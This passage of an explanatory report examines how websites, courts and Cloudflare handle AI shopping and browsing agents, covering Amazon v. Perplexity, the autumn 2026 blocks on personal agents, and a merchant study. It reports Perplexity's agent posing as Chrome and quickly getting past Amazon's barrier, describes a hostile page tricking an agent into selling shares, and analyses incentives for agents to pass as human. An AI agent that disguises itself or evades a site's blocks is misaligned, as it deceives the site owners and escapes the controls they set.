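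Card-network rules now address purchases made by agents, and de Valois-Franklin and colleagues argue that a dispute can depend on what the agent was shown and what it accepted. The agent's own record may be the only evidence of what it saw when it decided. If a hotel changes its cancellation page the day after a booking, the traveller has little evidence against the hotel's version unless the hotel signed the terms or an independent party kept a copy. AP2's signed checkout helps if it includes the cancellation terms as well as the price.

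Signed mandates could also move losses from merchants to customers. US law limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but a purchase doesn't count as unauthorised if the buyer had the holder's actual, implied or apparent authority. If a traveller tells the bank they never agreed to a booking, the hotel may struggle to prove otherwise unless it has a mandate with the traveller's signature on a $600 limit. If it does, the traveller has a better complaint against the operator whose software left out the word "refundable". To prove that omission, the traveller needs a record of the original instruction, which the operator probably holds and the mandate doesn't contain.

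With x402, the traveller has even less recourse, because no bank can reverse the payment. This makes x402 tolerable for buying a one-cent article but a poor way to pay for a hotel.

### When a price holds agents back

Charging for requests works well as a restraint when the harm comes from the number of requests. Galilee and colleagues give the example of a non-profit that publishes data and blocks anyone who exceeds its rate limit. It could instead charge heavy users to continue and spend the money on extra server capacity. If an agent got stuck in a loop, its owner would face a rising bill and have a reason to fix it.

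When pages are valuable to visitors, a price mostly determines who gets them. If an airline charges one cent for each of its 36,000 fare pages, a traveller comparing seven dates pays seven cents, and a scraper pays $360 for the full set. A rival airline would readily pay that, and might do so daily, but a student studying ticket prices probably couldn't afford it. The airline charging the fee may be content because it gets paid, but its price has excluded the student, who would have done it less harm than the rival.

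Chowdhury argues that blocking is already closing off the open web, as some fear prices will. Sites that can't tell a research crawler from a commercial one block both, whereas sites that set prices can admit archives and researchers free and charge companies that train models. This is an advantage over a blanket block, but it depends on visitors describing themselves truthfully. Southern's report on agent optimization suggests that sites may charge agents less if they explain their visits, which has the same weakness, since agents could give false explanations to get the discount.

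Charging per page does almost nothing to prevent abuse that takes only a few requests, because a one-cent charge won't deter someone placing an order with a stolen card or trying a stolen password. x402 may also give the site very little information about who paid, because the payment replaces the account. Cloudflare's gateway will let sites require a Web Bot Auth signature as well, but sites have to turn this on separately.

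Prices limit an agent more firmly when it has a fixed budget. The research agent with $10 must stop after 1,000 one-cent pages, even if neither its operator nor any website notices a problem. But whoever funds the agent's wallet controls that limit and can raise it by adding money. Chainalysis found that about 90% of the active wallets it tracked received more money within 30 days. Charging also changes the seller's incentives. A site owner who loses money on each automated visit wants fewer of them, while one who earns a cent from each has a reason to keep admitting a paying agent even when it behaves strangely.

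## Amazon v. Perplexity: can a site forbid a user's agent by law?

Amazon asked a US court to keep an AI agent made by the company Perplexity out of its customers' accounts. It won a temporary order in March 2026 but lost it on appeal in August. The agent is an optional "Assistant" in Perplexity's web browser, Comet, and can search a shop and place orders. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), describes the appeal ruling as the first by a federal appeals court on how computer-access law applies to AI agents.

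### How the dispute reached court

Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store, according to the law reporter SCC Online. In a cease-and-desist letter, Amazon (2025) wrote that Perplexity had once agreed to keep its agents out until the two companies settled on terms. In early August 2025, Amazon noticed Comet operating in customers' accounts anyway. Amazon says Comet identified itself as Google Chrome. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet's assistant.

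On 19 August, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version that got past it, according to the complaint quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September, sent its letter on 31 October and sued on 4 November. Perplexity replied publicly that an agent works for its user and that companies have no right to discriminate against people because of the AI they choose (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

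On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She considered the question close but thought Amazon would probably win. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect. A three-judge panel vacated it on 4 August, and on 10 September the court refused to rehear the case, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

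Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September, a day after it began blocking Meta's agent Muse. Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit about its servers.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1986 to punish hackers. The part that Amazon used covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or goes beyond the access they have, and so obtains information. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, and victims can sue if they show a loss of at least $5,000. Congress didn't define "access" or "authorization", so judges have had to decide what they mean on the web.

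Amazon's most helpful precedent was Facebook v. Power Ventures, from 2016. Power Ventures ran a website that combined a person's social media accounts in one place. Its users gave it their Facebook logins, and it sent messages through Facebook. Facebook told the company to stop and blocked its IP addresses, but Power Ventures switched to others. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the users' permission was no longer enough once Facebook had refused. The judges compared Power Ventures to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun, whom the bank can throw out despite the friend's permission. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes Chesney's injunction as extending this principle to AI agents.

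Later cases narrowed the law. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Supreme Court ruled that he had not broken the CFAA because he was entitled to use the database, even though not for that purpose. The Court asked whether the "gate" to the database was up or down, and worried that a broader reading of the law would turn ordinary breaches of a website's terms into crimes.

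A year later, in hiQ v. LinkedIn, the Ninth Circuit applied this idea to a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles. It reasoned that public pages have no gate, so copying them was probably not access without authorisation, even though LinkedIn had objected. In Meta v. BrandTotal, also from 2022, a federal trial court found that a browser extension did not access Meta's servers when it merely collected data Facebook had already sent to its users' computers.

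Amazon's accounts are password-protected and Amazon had told Perplexity to stay out, so its case on authorisation looked much like Facebook's against Power Ventures. The trial judge also cited "essentially undisputed evidence" that Amazon had spent well over $5,000, partly on staff who built tools to block Comet, as eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports. Perplexity's better argument was that it had not accessed Amazon's computers at all.

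### Who accessed Amazon's computers

Judge Milan Smith's opinion for the Ninth Circuit follows the path of a request. When a Comet user asks the Assistant to find a pack of batteries on Amazon, the software works like this:

1. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page in the user's browser and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
2. Perplexity's servers choose the next step, such as a click on a product, and send back an instruction.
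3. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser.
4. The browser requests the next page from Amazon, as it would if the user had clicked.

The judges first found that Perplexity doesn't communicate with Amazon's servers, because only the user's browser does. They then considered whether Perplexity uses the Assistant as a tool to access those servers. Amazon argued that Perplexity's own servers are not passive, since they send the Assistant instructions on where to go. Perplexity compared the Assistant to the browser feature that fills in a customer's address. The judges agreed with Perplexity that the user accesses Amazon and the Assistant only helps.

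The Assistant couldn't be the offender either, because the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer and the judges called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They also cited the rule of lenity, which holds that courts should read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had broken the CFAA, its customers might have committed a crime by helping it.

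Amazon's claim under California's own computer-access law failed for the same reason. McCarthy (2026) notes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the California law is broader, and the court accepted that it covers a person "causing the access". The court's rejection of this claim is the less convincing part of the ruling, because Perplexity's servers choose the click that causes the browser to request a page.

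Liability under the CFAA can't depend only on the path a request takes either. If a thief infects a customer's laptop and makes it log in to the customer's bank account, the thief's server never contacts the bank, but the thief is still the one who broke in. Comet differs because its user installed it and gave it the task. The user's direction therefore has to matter a lot, and the result could change for an agent that gets less of it.

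The ruling is also narrow. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the judges did not decide the questions of authorisation or the $5,000 loss, and left open whether a developer with more control over its agent would be accessing the site. Power Ventures is still good law. Because this was an appeal over a temporary order, the judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. If Amazon can now show that Perplexity's servers did contact its own, that would remove the factual basis for the ruling.

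### What each side wanted to protect

Amazon argued that Comet put customers' account data at risk. It also said disguised agents strain its advertising systems, which have to identify automated traffic before billing advertisers. Amazon warned in its rehearing request, quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent* (2026), that the ruling had weakened site owners' power to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" in their secure systems.

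The advertising argument supports requiring agents to identify themselves more than it supports banning them. If the Assistant identified itself, Amazon could leave its visits out of advertisers' bills. But Amazon had already said it would not admit the Assistant, so Perplexity had little reason to make the Assistant easy to recognise. Perplexity told the court that Amazon's real aim was to stifle rivals in AI, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026).

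Several groups outside the case filed briefs supporting Perplexity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, filed one with Mozilla, the AI research group EleutherAI and two others. EFF says it told the judges that Comet's users, not Perplexity, access Amazon. The judges wrote that EFF's explanation "articulates the nature of the system most clearly".

The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute were concerned about journalists and researchers who investigate online platforms. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* summarises their brief, which explains that these investigators often use automated tools and ask volunteers for access to their accounts. On Amazon's reading of the CFAA, a platform could make the rest of a team's research a possible crime by sending it a letter. That is a strong reason to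 keep the law narrow, but a weaker reason to deny a shop every civil remedy against a commercial agent, and the judges didn't go that far.

### The same purchase from a cloud-hosted agent

If the customer instead sends a cloud-hosted agent to buy the batteries, the operator's machine contacts Amazon, so the answer to the judges' first question changes. Wilson Sonsini's lawyers advise agent makers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents visit.

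An operator could still argue that the customer, not the operator, accesses Amazon, just as a person who shops on a library computer is the shopper, not the library. The opinion gives this some support by noting that the judges in Power Ventures assumed access without much analysis. But unlike an agent, a library doesn't choose which links its visitors click. At the hearing in June, according to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. That description fits a cloud-hosted agent better than Comet.

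If a court found that the operator had accessed Amazon, the outcome would depend on whether the access was authorised. Under Power Ventures, a letter from Amazon would probably be enough to withdraw authorisation for customers' accounts. For product pages that anyone can read, hiQ favours the operator.

| Agent | Whose computer contacts the shop? | The operator's likely position under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|
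| Comet's Assistant | The user's | No access, on the evidence in August |
| Cloud-hosted, logged in to an account after the shop has refused | The operator's | At serious risk, because of Power Ventures |
| Cloud-hosted, reading public pages | The operator's | Fairly safe, because of hiQ |
| Local, acting on a standing instruction | The user's | Unclear, and dependent on who controls the agent |

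The law therefore gives operators worried about lawsuits a reason to move their browsers onto customers' laptops, even though signing is hardest to arrange there. A local agent has the best legal protection, and a site can hardly tell it from its user. A cloud-hosted agent is easier to recognise and faces more legal risk. If it signs its requests, each signature is evidence that the operator's machine contacted the site.

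### An agent that acts with little direction

Suppose instead that a user tells a local agent, "Never let us run out of coffee." Three weeks later, while the user is asleep, the agent opens Amazon on the user's laptop, compares brands and places an order. The user's browser still contacts Amazon, as in Comet's case, but the user doesn't know about the visit.

The CFAA requires intentional access. Perplexity argued that any intent was the user's, since the Assistant did only what the user asked. At the hearing, Judge John Hinderaker, a panel member, wondered whether an AI agent ever has intent and said the 1986 law was "not really built" to consider AI.

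A court could treat the standing instruction like a monthly subscription, where the buyer intends each delivery without thinking about it. This seems the most likely result for the coffee. That reading would be harder to defend if the user had told the agent to avoid Amazon, or if Amazon had blocked the agent and the agent had found its own way around the block. The operator might then be responsible if its servers produced the workaround, particularly if it had designed the agent to get past blocks.

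But if the operator had not intended this either, the CFAA might apply to nobody. An agent that runs an open model entirely on the user's laptop raises the same problem, because its developer has no server sending it instructions. A negligence claim would fit such cases better, since it depends on whether someone took reasonable care and doesn't require intent.

### What a site can still do

A footnote in the opinion says that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Customers who send an agent to the site against those terms may be breaking a contract, and Amazon could close their accounts or sue them. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on McCarthy's post, asks whether customers could also face claims under the CFAA, now that they are the ones accessing the site. Van Buren should protect most of them, because customers are entitled to access their own accounts.

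Contract law can be effective. Although hiQ had won on the CFAA, a trial court later found that its scraping and fake profiles had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray. That agreement bound hiQ itself, but a shop may have no contract with an agent's operator.

Suing customers one by one makes little sense. If Amazon loses 50 cents of advertising income each time an agent visits in a customer's place, a customer who shops that way every week costs it $26 a year, while an operator with a million such customers costs it $26 million. Amazon could instead sue the operator for persuading customers to break their contracts (tortious interference). Its letters to Perplexity would help prove that Perplexity knew about the terms.

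Another possible claim is trespass to chattels, an old rule against interfering with other people's movable property. In Intel v. Hamidi (2003), California's Supreme Court refused to apply it to a former employee who had sent critical emails to thousands of Intel's staff, because the emails had not damaged or slowed Intel's computers. One agent buying batteries won't slow Amazon's computers either, but a site with thousands of agents reloading its pages would have a better claim. US copyright law also forbids bypassing technical barriers that control access to copyrighted works, and the Ninth Circuit left open whether that rule could apply to agents.

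Goldman recalls that Ticketmaster won a 2007 case against RMG, whose software helped brokers buy up tickets. As he understands the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves while RMG relayed their requests through its own addresses to avoid blocks. A court could likewise hold an agent's operator responsible under one of these other theories. Goldman doubts there is an easy answer, because site owners need legal power to turn away hostile visitors but tend to claim more power than they need.

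The ruling does not give Perplexity a right to enter Amazon's store, so Amazon can still block the Assistant whenever it detects the agent. Nothing in the opinion supports Perplexity's claim that a site must accept whatever AI its customers choose. But Amazon's August 2025 barrier lasted less than a day, and the company can no longer rely on the CFAA to deter operators of local agents from bypassing the next one.

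### Other courts and countries

Courts elsewhere do not have to focus on whose computer contacted the site. In 2024, a federal jury in Delaware found that Booking.com had violated the CFAA by inducing another company to access the login-protected part of Ryanair's website. The judge set the verdict aside in January 2025 because Ryanair had not proved a loss of $5,000.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function in order to gain unauthorised access to data on any computer. Perplexity's servers arguably cause a customer's laptop to perform a function when they send the Assistant an instruction to click. Under that wording, a dispute like Amazon's would probably depend on whether the customer or the shop has the right to authorise the visit.

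A 2013 EU directive requires member states to make it a crime to access a computer system intentionally and without right, at least in serious cases where the offender breaches a security measure. Under that rule, a software update that gets an agent past a site's barrier could matter more than the path the agent's request takes. The EU's Court of Justice has also ruled that when EU database law doesn't protect a database, it doesn't stop the owner from restricting the database's use by contract, though national law might. That case, Ryanair v. PR Aviation (2015), involved a price-comparison site that had collected fares from Ryanair's website.

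The EU's 2015 payment services directive gives customers the right to let a licensed company read their payment accounts or start payments for them online. The company must identify itself to the bank each time, and the bank can refuse it only for objective reasons, such as evidence of fraud. The directive puts no such duty on shops, so a shop might still block an agent that the customer's bank has to admit.

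## The blocking of personal agents in autumn 2026

Few companies had to decide whether to admit personal agents until September 2026, when Meta and OpenAI each launched one. According to Arkose Labs' *Our response to the OpenAI-led open letter on cyber defense*, Meta released Muse on 8 September to adults in the United States through phone apps, the web and WhatsApp, and made most ordinary uses free. OpenAI launched Dots later that month, and both agents run in the cloud.

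Amazon blocked Meta's Muse assistant twelve days after it launched. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, and that it had already asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from the assistant entirely. Robots.txt did not help Amazon because Muse had no user-agent name to list in the file. The Ninth Circuit had also just rejected Amazon's use of hacking law against Perplexity. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) reports that Amazon therefore relied on its Conditions of Use. Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (TechSpot, 2026).

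By mid-October, banks, an airline and a review site were also refusing agents. *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)* (Neely, 2026) summarises The Verge's 17 October article about them. The last column of the table is a judgement about the motive, because a company's stated reason doesn't always make its motive clear.

| Company | What it does | Stated reason | Probable motive |
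|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Keeps Muse from shopping on its site | Security, privacy and transparency | Security and rivalry |
| JPMorgan Chase | Refuses agents that log in as a customer | Security | Security |
| Charles Schwab | Refuses agents that log in as a client | Security and unclear liability | Security |
| Delta | Stops agents from booking tickets | Unclear | Perhaps rivalry |
| Yelp | Admits only agents that pay | Its data licensing programme | Licensing |
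| Walmart | Sometimes stops agents with a test for humans | None, since it works with agent companies | Accident |

### Security, rivalry, licensing and accident

The banks have the clearest security case for blocking agents. According to *划清界限* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, told Bloomberg that neither the bank nor its customers can control a third-party agent, and that it is unclear who is responsible if something goes wrong. Suppose a hostile web page tricks an agent into selling a client's shares. If the agent logged in with the client's password, Schwab's records would show an ordinary sale. It would be hard to say who should bear the loss, because the client never asked for the sale, Schwab followed what looked like a valid order, and the agent operator's terms may exclude liability.

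Schwab does let outside AI models look up balances and research through a dedicated MCP server, but not move money. An agent tricked by the hostile page might still reveal the client's balance, but it couldn't sell anything. This makes Schwab's explanation more credible, because the company is stricter where a mistake would be expensive.

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on an earnings call that the bank doesn't let third-party agents access its systems as they please. A spokesperson added that the bank refuses any agent that tries to log in with a customer's credentials. It can apply that rule only to agents it detects. Bank of America forbids agents to move money, 金融界 reports.

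Amazon's security and commercial motives are harder to separate. An agent inside a shopping account can see addresses and spend money, so the security concern is real. But Amazon also complained about transparency, and a company with that complaint would normally ask that Muse identify itself. Amazon instead asked Meta to remove the site altogether. Amazon also has its own AI shopping assistant. Bishop sees the block as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship when agents do the buying.

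Delta may have a similar concern. Neely argues that a business that spent twenty years building a direct relationship with its customers doesn't want an intermediary that answers their questions, keeps their data and takes a share of the profit. An airline also sells seats, bags and its loyalty scheme during booking, and an agent told to find the cheapest fare would skip them.

Yelp's objection is easier to resolve because an operator can pay. Neely calls its policy "a price list, not a principle".

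Some blocks are accidental. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), an automated summary of a TechCrunch article from 6 October, reports that tests meant to keep out bots were stopping agents even at Walmart, which works with agent companies. Users also reported new blocks at Cars.com and Amtrak. A user who sees an error page can't tell whether the company chose to refuse agents or its software mistook the user's agent for a scraper, so lists of sites that "block agents" probably include some that do so unintentionally.

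### Cloudflare's default for pages with ads

Other sites block agents because of a default setting their owners may never have looked at. In July 2026, Cloudflare announced new defaults for sites joining its network from 15 September. The defaults block training crawlers and agents on pages that display ads, unless the owner changes the setting, but still allow search crawlers. They also apply to new sites added by existing customers, according to Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies*.

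Cloudflare's software detects which pages have ads. On those pages, it blocks the agents Cloudflare has verified and some unverified programs that it puts in the same category, according to Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots*.

Lee and Becker explain that an ad is a sign that the owner wanted a person to see the page. This describes a newspaper well, since an agent reads the article and ignores the ad that pays for it, but it fits a shop less well. A new bookshop with a banner ad on each book's page would turn away an agent that had come to buy a book, even though the sale might be worth far more than the ad.

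Owners can change the setting, but the default matters most when few of them do. Suppose 1,000 new sites carry ads and only 50 of their owners ever adjust the agent setting. The other 950 sites will refuse agents if Cloudflare blocks them by default and admit them if it allows them by default, even though the owners' opinions are the same in both cases.

Nobody has published how many Cloudflare customers keep the default. A study of merchants' sites by de Valois-Franklin and colleagues offers a rough comparison. Of the 428 sites with a readable robots.txt file, only 91 mentioned any AI crawler or agent there. Some of the other owners may have been happy to allow them all, but many had probably never considered the question.

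Default settings can also let agents in. Neely notes that Google automatically enrolled merchants on the shopping platform Shopify in a checkout for agents. A small shop that uses both Shopify and Cloudflare could find that Google had signed it up to sell to agents while Cloudflare was keeping them off its product pages.

### The November controls for personal agents

Cloudflare gave site owners finer control over agents on 4 November, according to its *See the agents, set the terms* (2026). Owners can now set a general policy for agents and a separate one for each of the leading personal agents. They can allow an agent, block it on pages with ads, or block it everywhere, according to AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds personal-agent analytics across security and account-abuse tools* (2026). When an owner adds a site, Cloudflare also asks whether the site earns money from pages with ads and adjusts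 its suggested settings accordingly.

Owners can also see which personal agents visit, how many requests each one makes and which pages it requests, so a shop can check what it would lose by blocking an agent. For example, if Muse makes 5,000 requests a month, the shop has reason to keep allowing it if almost all are for product pages and the checkout, but may block it if it mostly reads buying guides and never buys.

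A separate tool shows which agent made a login or sign-up request and for which account. If an account previously accessed only through Dots receives a login from Muse, the customer may have switched assistants, or someone may have stolen the password. The shop can investigate the account and, with a Hashed User ID, restrict it without blocking every other Muse user.

These controls cover only the agents that Cloudflare can recognise. Requests from other assistants "appear as ordinary traffic", according to Cloudflare's *Changelog*, so blocking every listed agent does not keep them out.

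### How merchants' sites treat an agent that gives its name

The merchant study by de Valois-Franklin and colleagues is the best available evidence on what happens to agents that identify themselves. The researchers defined three kinds of visitor:

- A simple program that downloads pages and gives its own name and its operator's web address.
- A headless browser, which loads pages fully, gives the same name and doesn't hide that it is automated.
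- An ordinary browser on a person's own device, which an AI assistant operates while the person approves each step. It sends the browser's usual user-agent string.

On 30 September 2026, they sent the first two programs to the home pages of 555 merchants that two large payment processors had publicly named as clients. The programs made about five requests to each site, obeyed robots.txt and never tried to get past a barrier.

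| Result at the home page | Simple program | Headless browser |
|---|---|---|
| Could read it | 418 | 423 |
| Met a refusal or a test | 87 | 108 |
| Received an almost empty page | 24 | 0 |
| Received no response | 22 | 20 |
| Stayed out because of robots.txt | 4 | 4 |

Most sites let both programs in. Neither program could read the home page at 105 sites (18.9%), including some that failed to respond. Seventy-six sites actively refused or tested both programs.

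Blocking was more common among retailers (29%) and travel sites (43%) than among sports venues or hotels and other lodging (about 8% each). The travel figure is uncertain because it comes from only 35 sites. Retail and travel sites attract scrapers that copy prices, which may explain part of the difference.

A few security companies may account for many of the refusals. At 119 sites, at least one of the two programs was refused or given a test. The researchers identified a bot-protection service at 91 of these sites, and one service, which they don't name, was responsible at 61. If that service changed how it treats agents that identify themselves, about half of the 119 sites might admit them without any merchant deciding to.

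The researchers used the third visitor, the assistant in a person's own browser, only in a closer look at four large merchants: an airline, a resort, a hotel and a subscription service. The airline, resort and hotel blocked the two self-identified programs from their offer pages, but the assistant could read them.

The programs may have failed for reasons other than giving their names. The ordinary browser ran on a different machine, with a person present. The researchers sent no unnamed program to the 555 sites for comparison, so some sites may have refused all automated visitors or anyone connecting from Ontario, where the researchers were. Their programs also carried no cryptographic signature and weren't registered with any security company, so a verified agent might have done better.

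The 18.9% figure comes from home pages on a single day, and the sample favours large brands. A merchant could also admit a program to its home page but block it at checkout. The choice of day probably matters little, because in a separate sample of 330 merchants, only 13 had an offer page where access changed between two visits.

The researchers all work for Evolutionairy AI, a company in Toronto, and they propose the benchmark as a tool for merchants and payment processors. They therefore benefit if merchants worry about being ready for agents. A commercial partner of the company, which runs a shopping agent, supplied 240 of the 330 merchants in the separate sample, but not the list of 555 sites. The researchers describe the weaknesses of their work at length.

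### Why an agent might not announce itself

An operator deciding whether its agent should identify itself has to compare the sites that would refuse the agent under each policy. Suppose it sends an agent on 1,000 errands to sites like the 555 in the study. If the agent identifies itself, about 189 errands fail at the home page. If half of the sites that refused it would have admitted it under an ordinary browser's name, about 95 of those errands failed because the agent identified itself. Nobody has measured the true share, but customers will notice the failures and may switch to a rival whose agent doesn't identify itself.

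Cloudflare's rules create a similar incentive. The table shows how a new site with the default settings and Cloudflare's usual bot blocking would treat three agents doing the same task.

| Agent | Can it read a page with ads? | Can it read other pages? |
|---|---|---|
| Verified by Cloudflare | No | Yes |
| Detected but not verified | No | No |
| Mistaken for a person | Yes | Yes |

Verification is worth having for an agent that Cloudflare would detect anyway, but it only adds restrictions for an agent that can pass for a person. This is consistent with the test by Wang and colleagues, in which Cloudflare's free tools stopped only Manus, a verified bot.

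Operators have reasons to identify their agents openly. Amazon's long dispute with Perplexity began partly because Comet looked like an ordinary Chrome browser, and a large company has more to lose from such a dispute than a start-up. Lee and Becker add that an operator that abuses its access can lose its trusted status across Cloudflare's whole network. But they also announced that verified bots would no longer get in by default, because access now depends on a bot's category. Losing trusted status is a smaller threat to an agent if site owners block its whole category anyway.

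The incentive is strongest for local agents and weaker for Muse, whose cloud addresses make it easier to spot.

### What a site could offer in return

A site that wants agents to identify themselves has to treat identified agents better than unidentified ones. It could do this by putting more obstacles in front of unidentified visitors, but people would then face more tests too. Neely expects this to make the web more annoying for everyone.

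The simplest reward for agents that identify themselves is reliable access. Galilee and colleagues suggest that signatures and anonymous tokens could let legitimate agents in "with less friction". A shop could let an identified agent skip CAPTCHAs and give it a higher request limit. This would help agents that currently get stuck by accident, such as those at Walmart, more than agents that already get in unnoticed.

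A site can give identified agents something its public pages lack. Schwab's server, for example, gives an agent a client's balance directly, so the agent doesn't have to click through pages it might misread. Shops could do the same with prices. When de Valois-Franklin and colleagues read the airline's, resort's and hotel's pages in the ordinary browser, they still couldn't confirm that any offer met the buyer's conditions. The resort's pages lacked tax information, and two of the airline's pages contradicted each other about refunds. A disguised agent would have reached the same pages and had to guess.

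The resort could instead give identified agents a signed offer with the full price, the tax and the cancellation rule. An agent could then check the price against its user's budget before booking, and the user would have evidence if the resort later charged more. None of the four merchants provided a signed offer before purchase.

A site could also promise not to punish all of an agent's users for one person's fraud. Cloudflare's November tools let sites keep that promise for logins and sign-ups.

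Marro and colleagues hoped that many agents would follow published rules. That depends on operators believing that a site will use an agent's name to apply its rules and not simply to block the agent. A bookshop that wants more sales can promise this convincingly, but a company that sees the agent as a competitor can't, and giving it the agent's name would only make the agent easier to block.

### The operators' reply and a shared standard

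Meta responded to the blocks by arguing that a business that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer behind it, Neely reports. This is a good argument for a small shop, whose customers can easily buy elsewhere. It is weaker for Amazon, because many customers will open the site themselves if Muse can't. It is weaker still for a bank, since few people would move their savings because an assistant couldn't log in. OpenAI has taken a more practical approach with its cloud browser by signing the requests and asking partner sites to let them through.

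Meta, Walmart, Stripe and other companies have also begun to develop an open standard for communication between agents and businesses, according to TechCrunch's October report, as cited by ClawBeat. The standard is meant to give agents a structured and secure way to deal with online services. In early December 2026 it was still unclear whether the group had produced a draft, how an agent would prove whom it works for, or when any site would start using the standard.

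The three named companies run an agent, a large shop and a payment service, so all gain when an agent completes a purchase. A standard between them could fix the accidental blocks fairly quickly, because Walmart does not want to block these customers. It could also help with the banks if it let an agent have narrow permissions, such as permission to read a balance, and settled who pays for mistakes. Yelp would still want its licence fee, and Amazon could still refuse Muse even if it adopted the whole standard.

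Meanwhile, Cloudflare's Trusted Agent Delegation coalition is taking its own proposals to standards bodies. If the two groups choose different formats, a small operator will have to support both, and a shop that supports only one will keep refusing some of the agents it wants.

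## What the controls enforce and who operates them

Even if agents and shops settle on one format, most sites will go on combining several controls, because no single one covers every visitor.

| Control | What it needs from the visitor | What happens if the visitor ignores it | Which agents it reaches | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt and AI preference lines | Software that reads the file and follows it | Nothing, unless the site also blocks the visitor | Mainly crawlers, plus fetchers whose operators choose to comply | The site writes the file. Standards bodies and AI companies define its terms |
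| Permission manifest | Software that looks for the file and follows it | Nothing, unless the server enforces the same limit | Almost none so far | The site, or the company behind its templates |
| Web Bot Auth | A domain, a key and a signature on each request | The site treats it as unidentified | Crawlers, fetchers and cloud-hosted agents | The IETF for the format, and each site or CDN for what a signature earns |
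| Delegation credential | A user's signed permission | It can't enter the account, unless it has the password | Agents that work in accounts, where the site accepts the credential | The identity provider and the site |
| Rate limits, tests and behavioural detection | Nothing | The site slows, tests or refuses it, if it notices | All agents, but local ones least reliably | The site or its CDN |
| Anonymous token | A token from an issuer the site trusts | It faces the site's ordinary tests | Potentially all, once the versions for agents are in use | The issuers, and the sites that choose them |
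| Payment gate | Money, and software that can pay | It gets no page, if the site recognises it as a program | Crawlers and agents that the site recognises | The site for the price, and the payment company for who can pay |
| Contract and computer-access law | An operator or user whom a court can reach | The site may close the account or sue | Cloud-hosted agents more than local ones | Courts and legislatures, and the site for its own terms |

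Rate limits, tests and detection are the only technical controls that work without the visitor's cooperation, so the others depend on them when a visitor doesn't cooperate. For example, a payment gate just refuses the request when the visitor doesn't pay. When Cloudflare announced its x402 foundation, sites on its network were already sending more than a billion 402 replies a day, and Cloudflare complained that these often got no response.

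The fallback is imprecise because it relies on IP addresses and pointer movements, which customers and scrapers may share. The cooperative controls are much more precise. For example, a delegation credential lets a site admit one user's agent for one purchase under $400, but only if the agent's operator chooses to participate. Local agents are the hardest to control with either method.

The last column shows that site owners write most of the rules, but someone else usually decides what a rule means or whether it takes effect.

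### Why one control needs another

If the airline's robots.txt disallows AI training, its server must identify training crawlers to enforce that rule. Cloudflare tries to help with this through BotBase, its directory of known bots. Laxman explains in *BotBase for Operators* that operators declare how their bots use what they read, and Cloudflare checks the declaration against the preferences in a site's Content-Signal line. Because this check relies on the operator's own declaration, an operator that lies about its crawler's purpose could get it through.

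Identifying agents is useful only if websites treat visitors differently because of it. Browserbase, which rents out browsers for agents, compares a signature to a passport, whose value depends on how many places accept it. If a website checks every signature but serves all visitors alike, agent operators gain nothing by signing.

Refusing an agent also fails if it can drop its signature and return looking like a person. Suppose half of all sites admit signed agents, while 70% fail to notice unsigned ones. Out of 1,000 errands, an agent completes 500 if it signs and 700 if it doesn't. Signing is the better policy only when more sites admit signed agents than miss unsigned ones. Sites can make it so by admitting more signed agents or catching more unsigned ones.

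Lee and Elmore's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* describes Precursor, a script that Cloudflare adds to a customer's pages to watch how a visitor behaves throughout a session. In one 24-hour period, it made 206 million evaluations across 73,438 zones, which are roughly websites. Many sessions passed from a person to an agent and back. A shop that refuses every session involving an agent would therefore lose some shoppers who browsed for themselves and only wanted help at the checkout.

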